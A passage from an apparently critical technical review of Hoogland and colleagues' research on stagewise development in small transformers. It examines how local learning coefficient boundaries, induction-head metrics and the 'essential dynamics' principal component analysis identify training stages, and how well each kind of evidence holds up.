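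Neighbouring estimates differ partly by chance, so the slope from one checkpoint to the next is unreliable. Hoogland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the estimates using a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points on a curve tend to have similar values. They compute this curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step and mark a stage boundary wherever the slope is zero.

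The slope passes through zero at a peak or a trough, but it may only come close to zero where the curve rises, flattens and rises again. For these cases the researchers choose a tolerance. A checkpoint counts as a boundary if the absolute value of the slope there is below the tolerance and smaller than at the neighbouring checkpoints. Without the comparison to neighbours, one flat stretch would produce a row of boundaries.

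In the language model's run, the estimate rises in LM1 and LM2, falls in LM3, and rises again in LM4 and LM5, so the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough. At steps 900 and 17,000, the rise only slows, so whether these steps count as boundaries depends on the tolerance. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), the first version of the paper, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues relaxed the tolerance for their regression transformer and found several more candidate boundaries.

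Three other choices affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, and whether to measure the slope against the training step or its logarithm. Once someone has fixed all four, a program can find the stages without further judgement.

Checkpoint spacing matters most at the start of training. Most of the analysis uses one checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives LM1 only nine checkpoints and LM5 330. Smoothing matters most for LM3, which lasts 2,000 steps and during which the estimate changes by only 1.57. Heavier smoothing could erase this stage, but lighter smoothing would leave more noise in the estimate late in training.

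The choice between linear and logarithmic time affects only some of the boundaries. If $t$ is the training step, the two slopes are related by

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t}=t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}$$

Since $t$ is positive, both slopes are zero at the same steps. For a given smoothed curve, the peak at 6,500 and the trough at 8,500 would therefore stay at those steps on a linear scale. The boundaries at 900 and 17,000 could move or disappear, because multiplying by $t$ changes where a nonzero slope is smallest and whether it falls below the tolerance.

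Hoogland and colleagues use the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on. The estimate rises about 550 times faster per step in LM1 than in LM5. On a linear scale, almost any slope late in training would fall within a tolerance loose enough to detect a slowdown at step 900.

A logarithmic axis can also make a gradual change look like a stage. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for transitions on a linear axis instead. It tracks vocabulary statistics and measures of how far they depart from a Poisson distribution, and finds that several of them turn sharply at the same time. Some transitions in small language models therefore don't depend on the logarithmic axis. However, the study used different models and measures, so it can't confirm the boundaries at 900 and 17,000.

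### The stages and their sizes

Hoogland and colleagues give the end of each stage, the change in test loss and the change in the LLC estimate. The last column of the table shows the change in the estimate divided by the change in $\log t$. LM1 has no entry there because $\log t$ is undefined at step 0.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss (nats) | Change in $\hat\lambda$ | Average slope in $\log t$ |
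|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | – |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | +11.4 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | −5.9 |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | +12.4 |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | +1.6 |

LM1 and LM2 take up 13 percent of the steps but account for 79 percent of the fall in loss and 85 percent of the net rise in the estimate. LM5 takes up two thirds of the steps, and the curve is almost flat throughout.

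The loss falls in every stage and has no clear plateaus, so someone looking only at the loss curve would probably not draw these boundaries. To find out what the model learned in each stage, Hoogland and colleagues measured several abilities and internal structures at each checkpoint.

### LM1: corpus bigrams

The bigram score compares the model's predictions with the corpus bigram table. The researchers fixed 5,000 contexts and one random position in each. If $a$ is the token at that position and $q(b\mid a)$ is the corpus bigram estimate for the next token $b$, the score is

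$$-\sum_b q(b\mid a)\,\log p_w(b\mid \text{context})$$

averaged over the 5,000 positions. The lowest possible score is the entropy of the bigram table, which a model reaches only by reproducing the table exactly.

Hoogland and colleagues found that the score was lowest around the end of LM1, when it was only 0.3 nats above this floor. The model's probabilities were therefore lower than the table's by an average factor of about 1.35 (a geometric mean weighted by the table). Second halves of words, such as "ire" after "des" and "le" after "strugg", were among the predictions that improved most in LM1.

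The score reaches its minimum close to step 900 and then gets worse, as it should when a model begins to use more than the last token. This minimum makes the score a good test of the boundary because it occurs at a particular step, whereas a steadily improving score would be compatible with a boundary almost anywhere.

### LM2: position and common n-grams

A corpus bigram depends only on the current token, so the model can learn bigrams without using token positions. To learn longer sequences, its heads need the position vectors to locate the tokens just before the current one.

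To test whether the model used these vectors, the researchers set them all to zero and compared the resulting loss with the normal loss at 13 places in the context, from the first token to the thousandth. Until the end of LM1, removing the vectors made a negligible difference at every place. From then on, the two losses diverged.

The vectors also came to vary mainly in one direction. By step 6,400, near the end of LM2, that direction accounted for 94.2 percent of the variance among the vectors for the 1,024 positions. Plots of the vectors resemble those of a random walk, but a random walk would have only about 61 percent of its variance in one direction. Hoogland and colleagues infer that the vectors lie roughly along a straight or curved line. This would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once, since neighbouring positions would have similar vectors.

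The n-gram score measures whether the model has learned common sequences in particular, or has only become better at using context. For a given $n$, the score is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{average loss on token } n \text{ of ordinary text}}{\text{average loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model predicts the common n-grams no better than ordinary text. If the ordinary loss were 5 nats and the n-gram loss 1.25, the score would be 4. During LM2 the scores for $n=3$ and $n=4$ rose sharply, to several times the baseline of 1.

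The researchers made the list of common n-grams by splitting each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary with the small model's own 5,000-token tokenizer. "Linux" becomes "L", "in", "ux", and "honorable" becomes "h", "on", "or", "able". GPT-2's tokens are mostly words and parts of words, so the score mainly measures whether the model can finish spelling a word, rather than whether it knows common phrases.

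Every n-gram on the list is also a single token for GPT-2. A model with the full vocabulary would therefore have nothing to complete, so it couldn't show the same improvement. This means the n-gram evidence for LM2 depends on the small vocabulary more directly than the prominence of LM1, which may also depend on it.

They don't rule out other changes in LM2, such as learning skip-trigrams. They also note that the run's progression resembles the one found in fully trained models of increasing depth. The match is loose at the middle step because they measured n-grams, not skip-trigrams.

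### Early links between the two layers

The heads that later form the induction circuit begin to work together near the start of LM2, according to a measure called K-composition. It estimates how strongly the output of a head in layer 1 affects the keys of a head in layer 2:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key weights of the later head, and $W_{OV}$ combines the value and output weights of the earlier one. Each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys do not depend on anything the earlier head writes. The score would be about 1/16, or 0.06, if the two matrices had unrelated orientations in the 256-dimensional residual stream.

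Heads 2:7 and 2:8, which later become induction heads, start to compose with first-layer heads early in LM2. In LM3 and LM4 they continue to compose with the previous-token heads, 1:2 and 1:5, while their composition scores with other first-layer heads fall in later stages. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the induction circuit are in place before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change.

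This conclusion relies on hindsight, because the researchers knew from the end of training which heads to examine. Early in LM2, the future induction heads also compose with other first-layer heads. They could be doing something else at that point, such as helping with n-grams, and take on the induction task later. The K-composition score can't show what a connection is for, because it measures only how strongly two heads are connected.

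### LM3 and LM4: the induction circuit

The researchers tested the attention heads on random tokens. Corpus statistics are useless in such text, so a head can do well only by following a general rule about position or repetition.

The previous-token matching score is how much attention a head pays from the last token of a sequence to the one before it, measured on 10,000 generated sequences of 16 to 64 tokens. For heads 1:2 and 1:5, the score rose during both LM3 and LM4.

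The prefix-matching score tests for induction heads. It uses another 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, in which a token A appears once in the first half, followed by B, and once more in the second half. In the main text of the first version, Hoogland and colleagues define the score as the attention from the second A to B, which is where an induction head should attend. But the appendix of the published version describes attention from the second A to the first A. A head that did this would match the repeated token without locating the token that followed it, so the appendix is probably misworded. The score for heads 2:7 and 2:8 rose during LM4.

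The in-context learning score (loss at token 500 minus loss at token 50, averaged over 100,000 texts) dropped in LM4, as expected if the induction heads had begun to affect predictions. The previous-token heads therefore begin to form first, then the induction heads, and the model's use of distant context improves with the induction heads, in an order that fits the mechanism.

LM3 is the only stage in which the LLC estimate falls. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues called such stages type B and suggested that the model might be simplifying what it had already learned. That is plausible for the regression transformer, where many weights shrink to zero while the estimate falls. They did not find this shrinkage in the language model, and they say only that the fall there may be related to interactions between heads. A blog post accompanying the first version, *stagewise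 development in neural networks*, describes the fall as mysterious.

Theory offers little help. In mathematical accounts of deep linear networks, training moves through increasingly complex approximations of the data, which would make the LLC rise. Singular learning theory does allow a fall. For $n$ data samples, Bayesian learning favours weights with a low value of

$$n\times\text{loss}+\lambda\log n$$

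so at equal loss it prefers a lower $\lambda$. But the language model was trained by gradient descent, and the relation between the two kinds of learning is unclear. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of the falling stages an open problem.

### Sensitivity to disturbance in each stage

The stage table's figures for LM3 also give the change in average loss at the disturbed weights that the sampler visits, which Hoogland and colleagues don't report. Dividing the change in the LLC estimate by the multiplier 21.7 gives the change in the gap between the checkpoint's loss and this average. Adding the change in the checkpoint's loss gives the change in the average itself. The results below are approximate because Hoogland and colleagues measured the loss and the LLC on different samples of text.

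| Stage | Loss at the checkpoint | Gap between the two losses | Average loss at disturbed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | +1.22 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | +1.04 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | +0.08 | −0.26 |

In LM4 the model's loss fell by 0.40 nats, but the average loss at the weights disturbed by the sampler's noise didn't fall at all. This makes sense for an induction circuit, which needs heads in two layers to match each other. In LM2, most of the improvement also disappeared when the sampler disturbed the weights.

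In LM3 the loss at the disturbed weights fell by more than the loss at the checkpoint, so the model was improving and becoming less sensitive to noise in its weights. This narrows the open question about LM3 to what made the model's existing abilities more robust just before the induction heads formed.

Under this calculation, a plateau in the LLC estimate means only that the loss at the checkpoint and the loss at the disturbed weights are falling at the same rate. A boundary at a peak or trough marks a change from improvements in loss that disappear when noise is added to the weights to improvements that remain, or the reverse. Either degeneracy or ordinary curvature could cause such a change.

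### LM5: improvement without a named ability

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in behaviour or structure during LM5, and *stagewise development in neural networks* labels the stage "final convergence". But the model was still improving: the loss fell by 0.34 nats, almost twice as much as in LM3 and nearly as much as in LM4. This raised the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens by about 40 percent.

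The model therefore improved a great deal in some way that didn't show up in any of the chosen metrics. It may have learned many small things, such as rarer n-grams and facts about particular words, each too minor to change the shape of the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to be separated by plateaus, and they don't claim that their list of developments is complete.

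### Repeat runs

The first version tested only one training run of the language model. The published version adds a comparison of five runs with different initial weights and training batch orders. To save time, the researchers used fewer sampling chains for the additional runs.

All five runs show stages LM1 to LM4. This is the best evidence that the coefficient's fall in LM3 isn't due to chance, since noise wouldn't produce a fall at the same stage in every run. But it doesn't rule out a systematic error in the estimator, which would recur across runs.

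LM5 is less stable. In three of the five runs, the procedure splits it into two additional stages. Hoogland and colleagues note that the main run's LM5 could also be divided, but they draw no conclusions from this because the late estimates are so noisy. Where a curve is nearly flat, small fluctuations can create or remove a plateau. The total of five stages is therefore less certain than the existence and order of the first four.

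The comparison covers the loss and LLC curves. A stricter test would compute the bigram score in every run and check whether its minimum moves with the first boundary. If one run reached the boundary at step 700 and another at step 1,100, the second run's minimum should also come later.

### The one-layer model

The one-layer model provides a test of this kind. At step 900, as in the two-layer model, its bigram score reaches its minimum, it begins to benefit from the position vectors, and its n-gram scores start to improve. This agreement is partly expected, because the bigram statistics depend mainly on the embedding and unembedding matrices, which are the same size in both models.

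The LLC curve has a different shape in the one-layer model than in the two-layer model. In the two-layer model, step 900 is the first boundary, where the rising curve slows down. In the one-layer model, the estimate stops rising at about step 400, falls until the second boundary at step 900, and then rises again. The researchers did not closely investigate this fall, but they note that it comes shortly before a bump in the loss curve, as the two-layer model's fall in LM3 does.

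These results support the method in one respect, since the turn from bigrams to n-grams again coincides with a plateau. They also show that the shape of the curve doesn't identify the event, because the same turn comes at a slowdown in one model and at a trough in the other. The one-layer model also has a boundary at about step 400 that matches no known change in ability. Either the model went through a transition that none of the metrics captured, or the procedure can produce false boundaries that can't be distinguished from true ones using the LLC curve alone.

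### How well the metrics confirm the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them. They say so openly, and it is a reasonable way to explore a new method. But many things change as a language model trains, and LM2 and LM4 each last thousands of steps, so a researcher who searches either stage will probably find some metric that changes within it. The paper has no estimate of how often randomly placed boundaries would match equally well.

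The induction scores are less open to this objection. Olsson and colleagues had already used prefix matching and the in-context learning score in 2022, so Hoogland and colleagues didn't invent them to fit their stages. The bigram score was also an obvious choice, given what Elhage and colleagues had shown about models without attention layers.

Some stage boundaries have stronger evidence than others. At step 900, the trends in the bigram score, the position vectors and the n-gram scores all change, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the boundary meant nothing. The evidence at step 8,500 is mixed. Prefix matching begins to rise in LM4, but previous-token matching rises through both LM3 and LM4, so it doesn't distinguish the two stages. By step 17,000 the induction circuit has formed, but nothing new is known to begin there. The claim in the published discussion that the stages "roughly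 coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour is fair.

Essential dynamics, a separate analysis of the model's outputs, finds turning points at steps 7,000 and 17,700, near two of the stage boundaries. This is useful support because the analysis doesn't use the sampler, though both methods use data from the same training run.

The evidence would be much stronger if one chose the tolerance and smoothing on one run, wrote down which score should turn at which boundary, and then applied everything unchanged to new runs. Testing a model with the full GPT-2 vocabulary would be especially informative, because if the first boundary became faint or disappeared, the prominence of LM1 would be largely a product of the tokenizer.

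### From "drives" to "suggestive evidence"

The claim about these stages changed between versions of the paper. In February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that in-context learning emerges in "discrete developmental stages" and that their analyses validated the stages as genuine. In an appendix, they admitted that the method went beyond what the theory justified.

*Stagewise development in neural networks* goes further, claiming that the stages validate "a major prediction" of singular learning theory. That prediction is about Bayesian learning, in which the favoured region of weights can change suddenly as the amount of data grows. Stages in a gradient descent run are consistent with this idea but don't test it directly. The post also concedes a "slight sleight of hand" in using the LLC away from critical points (where the gradient of the loss is zero).

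*Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, a shorter version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICML, kept the phrase "discrete developmental stages" and covered only the language model. In February 2025, a revision took the title *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The word "drives" implies that changes in degeneracy cause the changes in what the model can do.

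The final version, accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and posted in August 2025, has "and" in place of "Drives" in its title. In the abstract, Hoogland and colleagues describe "distinct periods of change" in degeneracy and call the result "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked. They leave the search for a causal connection to future work. They also present the two models as case studies and don't claim that other transformers will develop the same way.

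These experiments support only the weaker wording. The researchers computed the LLC estimates and the ability scores from the same checkpoints, and training changes both. The two could be correlated because degeneracy drives learning, because learning a new ability alters the degeneracy, or because something else causes both. To support "drives", someone would have to change the degeneracy by some independent means and show that the abilities then appeared earlier, later or in a different order. Hoogland and colleagues did not attempt this.

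### Other ways to divide a training run

*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) also divides training runs without a list of abilities, but it uses a hidden Markov model instead of the LLC. This kind of model treats a sequence of measurements as the output of a system that switches between a few unobserved states. Fitting it directly to the weights would take far too much data, so the method summarises each checkpoint with statistics of the weights. It then fits the model to these statistics from runs with several random seeds, and assigns each checkpoint to a state.

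*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies this method to the pretraining of language models. It computes 14 statistics for each checkpoint, including norms of the weights and summaries of their singular values, and puts them on a common scale so that those with large values don't dominate. Two model-selection criteria favoured five states. LM1 to LM5 are also five stages, but the match in number means little because the models, data and measurements all differ.

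A hidden Markov model needs no sampling, its statistics take little compute, and a formal criterion sets the number of states, whereas the plateau method requires a tolerance. But it represents training as a sequence of discrete states, so it will divide even a gradual process into pieces. Its statistics also describe the weights without reference to the loss, so they can change when the weights grow even if the loss around the checkpoint, and therefore the LLC, stays the same. Applying a hidden Markov model to the checkpoints of the two-layer run would show whether a boundary near step 900 appears without any use of the LLC.

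Other studies are only partly unsupervised. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) runs standard change-point detection algorithms on checkpoints of OPT, a family of language models. The algorithms find the boundaries automatically, but the curve they analyze was chosen in advance. It tracks the gap in perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so the algorithms can date only changes in grammatical ability.

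*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also starts with statistics chosen in advance. It uses regressions to measure how closely a model's predictions follow the frequency of each word and the frequency of five-word sequences. Early in training, the predictions increasingly follow single-word frequency, and at the peak of this phase the regressions explain 86 to 98 percent of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The influence of single-word frequency then declines while that of five-word sequences grows.

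This supports the view that models generally learn statistics of short word sequences before those of longer ones, in a wider range of models than Hoogland and colleagues tested. It also suggests a phase that their stages don't separate, in which a model learns how common each word is before it learns which words follow which. Such a model would do both within LM1, where the plateau procedure finds no boundary.

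## Essential dynamics: stages read from the path of the model's outputs

In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues also looked for stages with a method that doesn't use the LLC or its sampler. They followed the model's outputs through training and studied the shape of the resulting path. They called this method essential dynamics, after a technique for analysing simulations of moving proteins.

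Olsson and colleagues had already plotted such paths in 2022 for transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and noticed a sharp turn in them, but they had few checkpoints. With the denser checkpoints of the small model, the sharp turn turned out to be a smooth bend.

### From logits to a curve

The researchers choose 10,000 fixed positions, each from a different text. At every checkpoint they run the model on these texts and record one logit per position, apparently that of the token that came next in the text. The 10,000 logits are the checkpoint's coordinates in a 10,000-dimensional space, so the training run becomes a path through that space.

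Principal component analysis reduces this space to a few dimensions. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the checkpoints' lists with the average list subtracted, these directions are the eigenvectors of $AA^\top$ with the largest eigenvalues. A checkpoint's position along a direction is its score, written $\gamma_k(t)$ for component $k$ at step $t$.

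Hoogland and colleagues keep three components. In the language model, these account for 56, 15 and 7 percent of the variance, so the analysis leaves out the other 22 percent.

They then smooth each score over time with a Gaussian kernel, because the geometry depends on derivatives, which noise would otherwise dominate. The kernel's standard deviation grows from 50 at the start to 160 at step 30,000, but they don't give the unit. If the unit is one saved checkpoint (ten steps), the kernel is hundreds of steps wide by LM3, a stage that lasts only 2,000 steps.

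Raw logits are slightly awkward for this purpose. Adding 1 to all 5,000 logits at a position leaves every probability unchanged but moves the recorded point. Part of the path could therefore come from changes that don't affect the predictions. Log-probabilities would have avoided this.

### Circles, vertices and cusps

To find places where the smoothed curve turns in a particular way, the researchers plot it in two dimensions for each pair of components, giving three plots. At each point of a plotted curve they draw the osculating circle, which touches the curve, runs in the same direction and bends equally sharply there. The centres of these circles form a second curve, the evolute.

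At most points, the curve soon leaves its osculating circle because its curvature is changing. At a vertex, such as the tip of a parabola, the curvature is momentarily steady, so the curve follows the circle for longer.

Take the curve $(t,\,1-t^2)$, an upside-down parabola with its tip at $(0,1)$. The squared distance from a point on the curve to $(0,\tfrac12)$ is

$$t^2+\left(\tfrac12-t^2\right)^2=\tfrac14+t^4$$

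The terms in $t^2$ cancel, so the first three derivatives of the squared distance are zero at $t=0$. At $t=0.1$ the squared distance has grown only from 0.25 to 0.2501. The curve has a vertex at its tip, with an osculating circle of radius 1/2 centred at $(0,\tfrac12)$. Hoogland and colleagues print the centre as $(0,1)$ in one place, which must be a mistake, since that point is the tip.

The other osculating circles have centres at $(-4t^3,\,\tfrac12-3t^2)$. As $t$ passes through zero, the centre rises to $(0,\tfrac12)$, stops, and goes back down, so the evolute has a sharp point there. Nearby osculating circles almost coincide and form a dark band on a plot. Both signs help the researchers find vertices by eye.

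The plotted curve itself can have a sharp point, called a cusp, where its first and second derivatives are both zero. Hoogland and colleagues prove that a cusp is a limiting case of a vertex in which the circle has shrunk to that point.

### Forms

Vertices are common (an ellipse has four), and flattening a curve onto a plane can create them. Hoogland and colleagues therefore do not interpret a vertex that appears in only one plot. They look for a form, which consists of a time $t_0$ and a point $Q=(q_1,q_2,q_3)$ in the space of the three components. At $t_0$ every plot must have a vertex or a cusp, and the centre in each plot must be the projection of $Q$. Each coordinate of $Q$ appears in two plots, so the centres in different plots can be inconsistent.

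Every point in this space corresponds to a list of 10,000 logits, so one can treat $Q$ as a set of predictions and examine what sort of text it makes likely. The model may never make these predictions itself, because its path bends around $Q$ without necessarily reaching it.

The squared distance from the path to the form is called the form potential:

$$E(t)=\lVert\gamma(t)-Q\rVert^2$$

While the path circles the form, this distance hardly changes, and the graph of $E$ has a flat bottom. Hoogland and colleagues call the period around it the form's range of influence. In an appendix they define a form by this flatness alone, requiring the first three derivatives of $E$ to be zero at $t_0$. They prove that agreement between the plots implies this condition.

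The word "form" comes from the mathematician René Thom, who used it for critical points. The language model's loss lacks the clear plateaus one would expect if training passed close to a critical point. Forms were meant to mark milestones in training runs without such plateaus.

### A heuristic that training exhausts

A toy model in the paper explains how the path could circle a point while the loss keeps falling. Suppose that a heuristic $h$ gives decent but imperfect answers on some set of inputs $J$. The correct answers are $f^*$, and $f_w$ is the network's output. Suppose also that on $J$, small changes to the weights move the outputs towards $h$ much more easily than towards the part of $f^*$ that $h$ gets wrong. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent then approximately minimises the sum of two terms:

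$$E_h=\sum_{x\in J}\lVert f_w(x)-h(x)\rVert^2,\qquad S=\sum_{x\notin J}\lVert f_w(x)-f^*(x)\rVert^2$$

If the network learns the heuristic quickly and everything else slowly, $E_h$ reaches its minimum while $S$ is still falling, and the total loss has no plateau at that moment. On the inputs in $J$ alone, however, a stage of training appears to have ended, and the path stays at a nearly constant distance from $h$.

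This shows that such an event is possible but doesn't derive one. To get a form, Hoogland and colleagues have to assume that the minimum of $E_h$ is flat to third order, as in the parabola example. An ordinary minimum isn't that flat. The assumption about $J$ also becomes harder to satisfy just when it matters, because the pull towards the heuristic weakens as the network approaches it, while the heuristic's error remains.

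For the language model, the corpus bigram table is an obvious candidate for $h$. The model's predictions come closest to it at about step 900 and then move away, while the loss falls throughout. Essential dynamics finds no form there. One possible reason is that the first 900 steps contain less than 2 percent of the saved checkpoints, so they have little influence on the components, and the smoothing would blur whatever happened in them.

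### The two forms of the language model

Hoogland and colleagues found two forms in the main run. They did not search LM5 systematically.

| | Form 1 | Form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step of the vertex | 7,000 | 17,700 |
| Range of influence | 6,500–10,000 | 17,500–25,000 |
| Coordinates of $Q$ | (99, −5, 14) | (−21, 33, 30) |
| Proposed content | starting new words | repeated patterns in the context |

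To interpret a form, Hoogland and colleagues looked at the positions where its logits were furthest from the average. In form 1, many of the highest values are at positions where the next token begins with a space, which usually means a new word, and many of the lowest are at positions where the next token continues a word. They summarise this as a heuristic to keep words short. A model that followed only this heuristic would suppress many correct word endings, but they suggest that other parts of the gradient make up for this.

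Form 1 lies almost entirely along the first component, which accounts for 98 percent of its squared length. This suggests that its preference for new words is mostly a property of that component, the main axis of the whole run, rather than of form 1 in particular. The same preference would then show up at any point far enough out on that axis. Hoogland and colleagues also note that form 1 and the first component look alike in this test.

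The model's score on the first component fell from 109 at step 7,000 to −31 at step 17,700, so the logits of correct word continuations rose relative to those of correct new words. This fits a model that is getting better at finishing words, which it had begun to do in LM2.

The evidence for form 2's content is better. Its extreme values tend to fall where a pair of tokens repeats an earlier pair in the text, which an induction head would use. In one example "diving" recurs after 32 tokens, and in another "Europa" recurs after 56. Such repeats are more common at the extreme values than at positions in general. This measure also separates form 2 from the second component, so the pattern isn't just a feature of one axis.

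Some of the extreme values are less meaningful. The first five examples among the lowest values are runs of the Unicode replacement character, which marks text that software failed to decode. These runs count as repeated patterns, but they have little to do with learning to copy names.

### Agreement with the boundaries of the LLC curve

The forms come shortly after two of the four LLC boundaries, those at steps 6,500 and 17,000.

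| LLC boundary | Nearby form | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | none | – |
| 6,500 | form 1 | 500 steps later |
| 8,500 | none | – |
| 17,000 | form 2 | 700 steps later |

If two forms were placed at random in the first half of the run, each would have a 22 percent chance of landing within 700 steps of a boundary, and both would do so about one time in twenty. The match is therefore better than chance would usually produce, though two forms are a very small sample.

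Form 1's range of influence also covers all of LM3 and continues into LM4, and the path of the outputs shows no sign of the boundary at 8,500. Essential dynamics thus supports the boundaries at the ends of LM2 and LM4, but it does not support the claim that LM3 and LM4 are separate stages.

The match is looser in the regression transformer. Its LLC boundaries are at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000, and its forms are at 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. Hoogland and colleagues count the first three forms as support for the first three boundaries, although the third form is about 20,000 steps early. The last form falls in the middle of a stage, and they suggest that this stage may divide further.

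### Random walks trace similar curves

The main objection to the method is that principal component analysis also produces smooth, neatly turning curves from noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed this in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), and Shinn discussed the same illusion in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). A random walk takes each step in a direction unrelated to the last. In a space with very many dimensions, its scores nevertheless approach regular waves:

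$$\gamma_k(s)\;\propto\;\frac1k\cos(k\pi s)$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 at the start of the walk to 1 at the end. Plotting one wave against another gives a Lissajous curve, a smooth figure whose rounded turns mark no event. Hoogland and colleagues accept the objection in principle. They say that such curves should be the null hypothesis and that a turning point alone isn't enough to show an important change.

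The sizes of the waves also determine how much variance each component explains. Component $k$ explains a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$, which can be compared with the shares in the two trained models.

| Component | Random walk | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The language model's shares are almost the same as a random walk's. Hoogland and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the model's position vectors, but not for the training path, where the result would have been much less favourable.

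Training lowers the loss, so it isn't a random walk, but the principal components of its path can still mostly reflect gradual drift through a large space. The question is whether the forms contain anything that such drift wouldn't produce.

### Replies to the objection

Hoogland and colleagues first note that the model's scores look like regular waves for only part of training. They plot these scores beside those of a simulated random walk with 10,000 dimensions and 5,000 steps, and the two visibly differ. But the simulated walk moves at a constant pace, while a model changes quickly at first and slowly later. A random walk with shrinking steps would be a fairer comparison, because it would also give distorted waves.

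Their main reply is that a form requires agreement between all three plots. This is a real restriction, but the plots are not independent, because they show the same three scores in different pairs. A random walk comes close to meeting the requirement, with matching vertices in two of the three plots. At $s=\tfrac12$ in the formula for the waves, the curve has a vertex in the plot of components 1 and 2 and another in the plot of components 2 and 3, both with osculating circles centred at the origin. The plot of components 1 and 3 has no such vertex, because the curve runs straight through the origin there.

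The timing of the forms is some evidence that they are not artifacts of a random walk. In a random walk, these vertices occur halfway through, which would be step 25,000 of the training run, and the forms occur well before that. But shrinking steps could move the halfway point, so this argument also needs a simulation with realistic step sizes.

Smoothing can't have directly flattened the bottoms of the potentials, because the graphs use unsmoothed outputs. Hoogland and colleagues call these flat bottoms "by definition evidence for a form".

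With three components, that definition is too easy to satisfy. A vertex requires three derivatives of the squared distance from a centre to be zero. In a plane, the centre has only two coordinates to adjust, so this happens only at special points. In three dimensions, the third coordinate makes it possible to find such a centre for almost any point on a twisting curve. The sphere around that centre through the point is called the osculating sphere.

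The squared distance from the random-walk curve $(\cos\pi s,\ \tfrac12\cos2\pi s,\ \tfrac13\cos3\pi s)$ to the point $(1,\,-0.75,\,0.42)$ also has a flat minimum, a third of the way along the curve. It changes by less than half a percent over about 13 percent of the walk, while the ranges of influence of the language model's forms cover 7 and 15 percent of its run. The centre in this example was chosen to make the distance flat, whereas Hoogland and colleagues took theirs from the plots. The flat minima for the language model's forms confirm that the centres were located sensibly, but they can't be used to distinguish a developmental event from an ordinary bend.

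The last reply is a set of numerical checks. If the plots agree exactly, then at the time of the form each score must satisfy

$$(\gamma_k-q_k)\,\gamma_k'=0$$

so the score is either momentarily stationary or equal to the form's own coordinate. Hoogland and colleagues set aside the scores that have a turning point nearby and compare the others.

| | Model's score | Form's coordinate |
|---|---|---|
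| Form 1, component 1 | 109 | 99 |
| Form 2, component 1 | −31 | −21 |
| Form 2, component 2 | 33 | 33 |

The numbers are fairly close, given that the first score changes by 140 between the two forms, but much of this agreement is automatic. When the second score is at a peak while the first is still changing, the curve in the plot of the two runs parallel to the first axis. The centre of its circle therefore lies directly above or below the curve at that point and has the same first coordinate. The check would succeed at any such peak, and for a random walk it succeeds exactly at the walk's halfway point.

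The same derivation gives a second condition, which Hoogland and colleagues state but don't test:

$$(\gamma_k')^2+(\gamma_k-q_k)\,\gamma_k''=0$$

If a score equals the form's coordinate, the second term is zero, so the slope must be zero too. Together the two conditions require all three scores to be stationary at once, so an exact form can exist only where the projected path stops. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a path circling a form. The first score evidently hadn't stopped at step 7,000, or it would have been among those set aside. So the language model has approximate forms at best, and the paper doesn't say how large a deviation is acceptable.

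None of these replies rules out the random-walk explanation. The content of form 2 is harder to explain as a random walk, since there is no reason to expect noise to affect repeated text in particular at about the time the induction circuit is complete. But a model that is learning to copy will change its logits on repeated text, so any large bend in its path at that time might have similar content.

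A direct test would be to generate many artificial paths with the same step sizes as the real run but random directions, apply the full procedure to each, and count the forms. If forms as clear as the two real ones were rare, the objection would be much weaker. Repeating the analysis with another 10,000 positions would also show whether the forms depend on the choice of text.

### After the first version

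Hoogland and colleagues left essential dynamics and forms out of their February 2025 revision, and they don't explain why in the main text. Principal component analysis remains only in the study of the position vectors, where they also cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction. They didn't look for forms in the repeat runs, so the evidence for the two forms still comes from a single run.

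*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* continues the analysis of output paths by applying principal component analysis jointly to many regression transformers, which puts all their paths on the same axes. This makes noise easier to recognise, because independent random walks would not be expected to turn in the same direction.

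## Tracking single attention heads, and tests in larger models

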